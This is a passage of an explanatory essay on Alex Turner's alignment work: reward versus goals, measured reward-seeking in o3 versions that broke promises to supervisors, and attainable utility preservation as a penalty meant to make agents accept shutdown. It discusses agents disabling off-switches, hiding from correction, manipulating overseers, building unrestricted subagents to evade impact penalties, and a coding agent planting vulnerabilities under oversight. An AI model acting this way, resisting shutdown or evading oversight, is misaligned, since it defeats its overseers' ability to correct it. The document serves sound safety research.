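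In May 2023, Turner added a note to the post calling it beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that the post conflates utility with reward. In the post's model, the reward function is the agent's goal, whereas in real reinforcement learning, reward is usually used to update the network that chooses actions.

Turner had argued in a 2022 essay that training an agent with reward need not make it want reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, and these were probably about trash. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but it won't necessarily want to seize it. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to, because rewarding itself for pressing the button would train it to neglect the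 trash. Turner also rejected the argument that selecting for reward must produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for reproductive success and people mostly want other things.

On this account, a theorem about which reward functions make correction optimal doesn't establish what a trained agent will do. The theorem would still apply to an agent that had learned to plan with a fixed utility function over final states, but a designer can't infer that function from the rewards used in training.

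Turner later conceded that the essay had overlooked that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the process that scores the model's outputs, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time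 if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This is good evidence that training can make a model care what its grader thinks, at least in this run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. Training conditions may explain the difference. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during training.

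Turner's conceptual point still holds, because none of this makes reward the goal by definition. But the practical advice to stop thinking of trained models as pursuing reward looks weaker than it did in 2022. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that refrains from cheating on a coding test only because it expects a grader to catch it. Such a model could accept correction for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification. The second would be incorrigible in just the way MIRI fears.

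## How does attainable utility preservation lead an agent to accept shutdown?

Before the power-seeking theorems, Turner worked on attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method for keeping mistakes in an agent's goal fixable. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP as a possible way to limit an agent's impact on the world without fully solving alignment.

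*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) models reward specification as a repeated game in which designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it after seeing what went wrong. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the machine it needs. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to do well by the correct reward function even though nobody has written it yet.

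Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has the agent preserve its ability to pursue other goals, even randomly chosen ones. Breaking a machine hinders every goal that needs the machine, so a robot that avoids hindering arbitrary goals will often avoid hindering the right one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that he had no formal explanation for this when he wrote the paper, and that his search for one led to the power-seeking theorems.

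### The penalty

The designers supply the main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. AUP then replaces R with a new reward:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

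Doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty without changing any of the goals, and dividing the penalty by the scaling term cancels this out. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Knocking over a vase lowers the first to 4 and doesn't change the second. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 20, so at λ = 0.67 breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by about 0.2. The robot will walk around the vase unless the shortcut adds more than that to its reward.

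### Three design choices

AUP builds on relative reachability, a method from DeepMind. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides any side-effect penalty into a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. The paper's measure is the average reduction, over all states, in how easily the agent can reach each state compared with the baseline. AUP uses the agent's ability to pursue arbitrary reward functions instead of its ability to reach states.

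The obvious baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt.

An inaction baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent never acted, removes that problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase is broken in the baseline. AUP uses a *stepwise* inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for the rescue and never for doing nothing.

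AUP also penalizes absolute change, whereas relative reachability penalizes only decreases. Shutdown explains why AUP penalizes increases in an agent's abilities. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue almost any goal. Hiding from them raises its abilities compared with that baseline, so a decrease-only penalty would not discourage hiding. The absolute penalty also applies if the agent shuts itself down when it would otherwise keep running, because that greatly decreases its abilities.

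The third choice concerns delayed effects. Suppose the agent enters a permanent off state unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps, and the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. At γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, which Turner and colleagues value at γ/(1 − γ) = 249. Disabling the switch right away therefore incurs a penalty of only 1. The agent is never off in either case, so the difference should arguably be zero, which would leave no penalty at all for disabling the switch.

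The comparison fails because Qᵢ assumes that the agent, after one idle step, will go on to do whatever is best for Rᵢ, including disabling the switch. Comparing rollouts, which are simulated futures several steps long, fixes this. In one rollout, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing, so it ends up still on, with prospects worth 250. In the other, it does nothing throughout and ends up off, with prospects worth 0. The penalty is now 250, though a decrease-only penalty would still be zero.

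A rough calculation shows how this changes the agent's choice. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, which ends the episode. Ending the episode leaves the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so it incurs a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.67, the agent's net reward is about 0.33. Under the one-step comparison, disabling the switch adds a penalty of less than 0.003, so the agent disables it. With rollouts, disabling the switch adds a penalty of about 0.67, which brings the total to about −0.34. Doing nothing gives 0, so the agent lets people shut it down.

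### Experiments

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five small gridworlds. Options tests whether the agent irreversibly pushes a crate into a corner, and Damage tests whether it bumps into a pacing person. Correction tests whether it disables its off-switch. Offset tests whether it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back, and Interference tests whether it blocks a pallet on its way to a person. By default, they used 30 random auxiliary reward functions, with λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996, though five functions were enough to avoid side effects.

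They also changed one design choice at a time:

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP | None |
| AUP without a model or rollouts | Correction |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Offset |
| AUP with decrease-only penalty | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without interfering with the off-switch, so it has to leave the task unfinished to pass the test. The model-free version, which learns by trial and error and can't simulate rollouts, left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that setting it never finishes a level, because the penalty for reaching the goal would exceed the reward.

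The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, which Turner and colleagues tested with an inaction baseline and a decrease-only measure. They expected it to pass all five tests with the design choices they used for AUP. The results are therefore stronger evidence for those choices than for using auxiliary rewards instead of reachability. AUP's practical advantage is that it doesn't have to estimate how easily the agent can get from every state to every other.

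Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of possible states. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green cells, which the reward ignores. Random reward functions over so many states would be too hard to learn. They therefore trained a network on frames from random exploration to compress what the agent sees into one number, and used that number as the single auxiliary reward. The comparison is with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty:

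| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty for any change from the starting grid caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward, and in the fourth task it usually earned none. So AUP's advantage is clearest where the world changes by itself. AUP also needs tuning, because at high values of λ the agent stopped moving. None of the four tasks has an off-switch, so the case that AUP makes agents accept shutdown still rests on the small gridworld.

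### Why the incoherence result doesn't apply

In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, Turner argued that AUP avoids the problem with the three-letter model because its reward changes with the environment's dynamics. AUP measures its penalty against what would happen if the agent did nothing. If people would then correct the agent to C, that correction is the baseline, and AUP penalizes the agent for ending up with different abilities.

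For example, suppose the main reward is 3 for ending at A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and there are three auxiliary goals, each giving a reward of 1 per step spent at a different letter. An agent stuck at C after correction can fulfill only one of these goals, whereas an uncorrected agent can walk to any letter and fulfill any one of them. The average difference in ability across the three goals is 2/3. With λ = 4 and no scaling term, this gives a penalty of about 2.7.

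If people are going to correct the agent to C, accepting is worth 1 and disabling the mechanism to reach A is worth 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, so the agent accepts. It would also accept correction to A or B. If people don't plan to correct it, the baseline is an uncorrected agent. Leaving people alone and walking to A is then worth 3, while manipulating them into correcting it is worth at most 0.3, so the agent leaves them alone.

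No utility function over final states could strictly favor both of these behaviors, but AUP does so by ranking a corrected C above an uncorrected A in the first world and below it in the second. Within each world, the agent still maximizes one reward function and is coherent. Turner's explanation is that the dynamics carry information about what people want, because what people do by default reflects their preferences.

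If λ is below 3, however, the penalty is too small, and the agent in this example would disable the mechanism when facing correction to C. Turner said in the comments that AUP solves the problem of weakly optimal manipulation, but this claim seems too strong for the version in the post. In the earlier example of the erased memory, manipulating and waiting lead to the same final state, so a penalty computed from final states is the same for both.

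### Where AUP fails

Turner never presented AUP as a solution to corrigibility. The post limits the claim to a fairly narrow range of situations, in which the agent is shut down immediately if it does nothing. If shutdown is due only after the rollouts end, the agent is still running in both simulated futures, so the penalty for disabling the switch is small again.

On AXRP, Turner said that AUP does little to prevent manipulation, except where manipulation is a way of gaining power. He concluded, "I don't think you should call an AUP agent corrigible", at least if the agent is capable enough. He also agreed that AUP is more useful if people can already correct the agent, since otherwise the agent will keep pursuing a flawed goal, only more gently. AUP also doesn't address whether training gives an agent the goal its designers specified. Turner thought that even a perfect limit on impact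 might not last, because competing firms would be tempted to loosen it.

The stepwise baseline can penalize an agent for preventing damage that its own earlier action would cause. Suppose an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will then blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized for closing the door and saving the vase. Using rollouts also penalizes the agent for opening the door, even if it always meant to close it. Turner had no clean fix, since the baseline doesn't distinguish the wind's effects from people's responses to what the agent did.

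Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, raised a more damaging objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his example, the auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and the agent can build a second robot from nearby parts. It programs the robot to stand still for two turns and then act without restriction. Building the robot incurs no penalty because the agent itself could still reach the red button as quickly as before. From then on, the agent does nothing, which is never penalized, and the robot carries out the agent's task without penalty.

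Inaction rollouts partly restrict the second robot, but it can still gain power that the agent couldn't gain without a penalty, as long as the agent doesn't control it. Armstrong argues more generally that AUP measures what an agent *could* do, so the agent can evade the penalty by restricting its own future actions. The second robot also need not obey shutdown commands, which the fourth demand of the 2015 shutdown problem was meant to prevent.

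Turner tried to repair the measure in 2020 by using the agent's own main reward as the auxiliary goal and penalizing only increases in its ability to earn that reward. An agent can't hide a gain in that ability while making use of it. But Armstrong pointed out that the agent still receives no penalty for doing nothing, so building a subagent could still be worthwhile. Turner thought this was probably fixable and listed it as an open problem.

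### Later uses

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes AUP one of five terms in an agent's utility and extends it to cases where the agent is unsure what state it is in. The AUP term ranks fourth, below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and above the task. Nayebi proves that an optimal agent of this kind defers to people in a one-round off-switch game. The deference comes mainly from the first term, which directly rewards waiting for a person's decision, so the proof gives little evidence that AUP makes an agent corrigible.

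Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. They drop the scaling term and adjust λ during use, raising it after harmful actions and lowering it after safe ones. They prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below a target the user picks, even in adversarial situations. When they told a coding agent to plant vulnerabilities in some of its patches, a vulnerable patch was selected in 5.0% of cases with a 5% target, compared with 55% without oversight. The share of problems solved fell from 29% to 14.3%.

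Because this method chooses among actions that a model has already proposed, the model doesn't need to adopt the penalty as its own goal. The guarantee requires a baseline action that is always harmless and, in its basic form, an accurate report of the harm after every step. It limits only how often harm occurs, so an agent that resisted shutdown only once could stay well within the target rate. Overman and Bayati warn that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.
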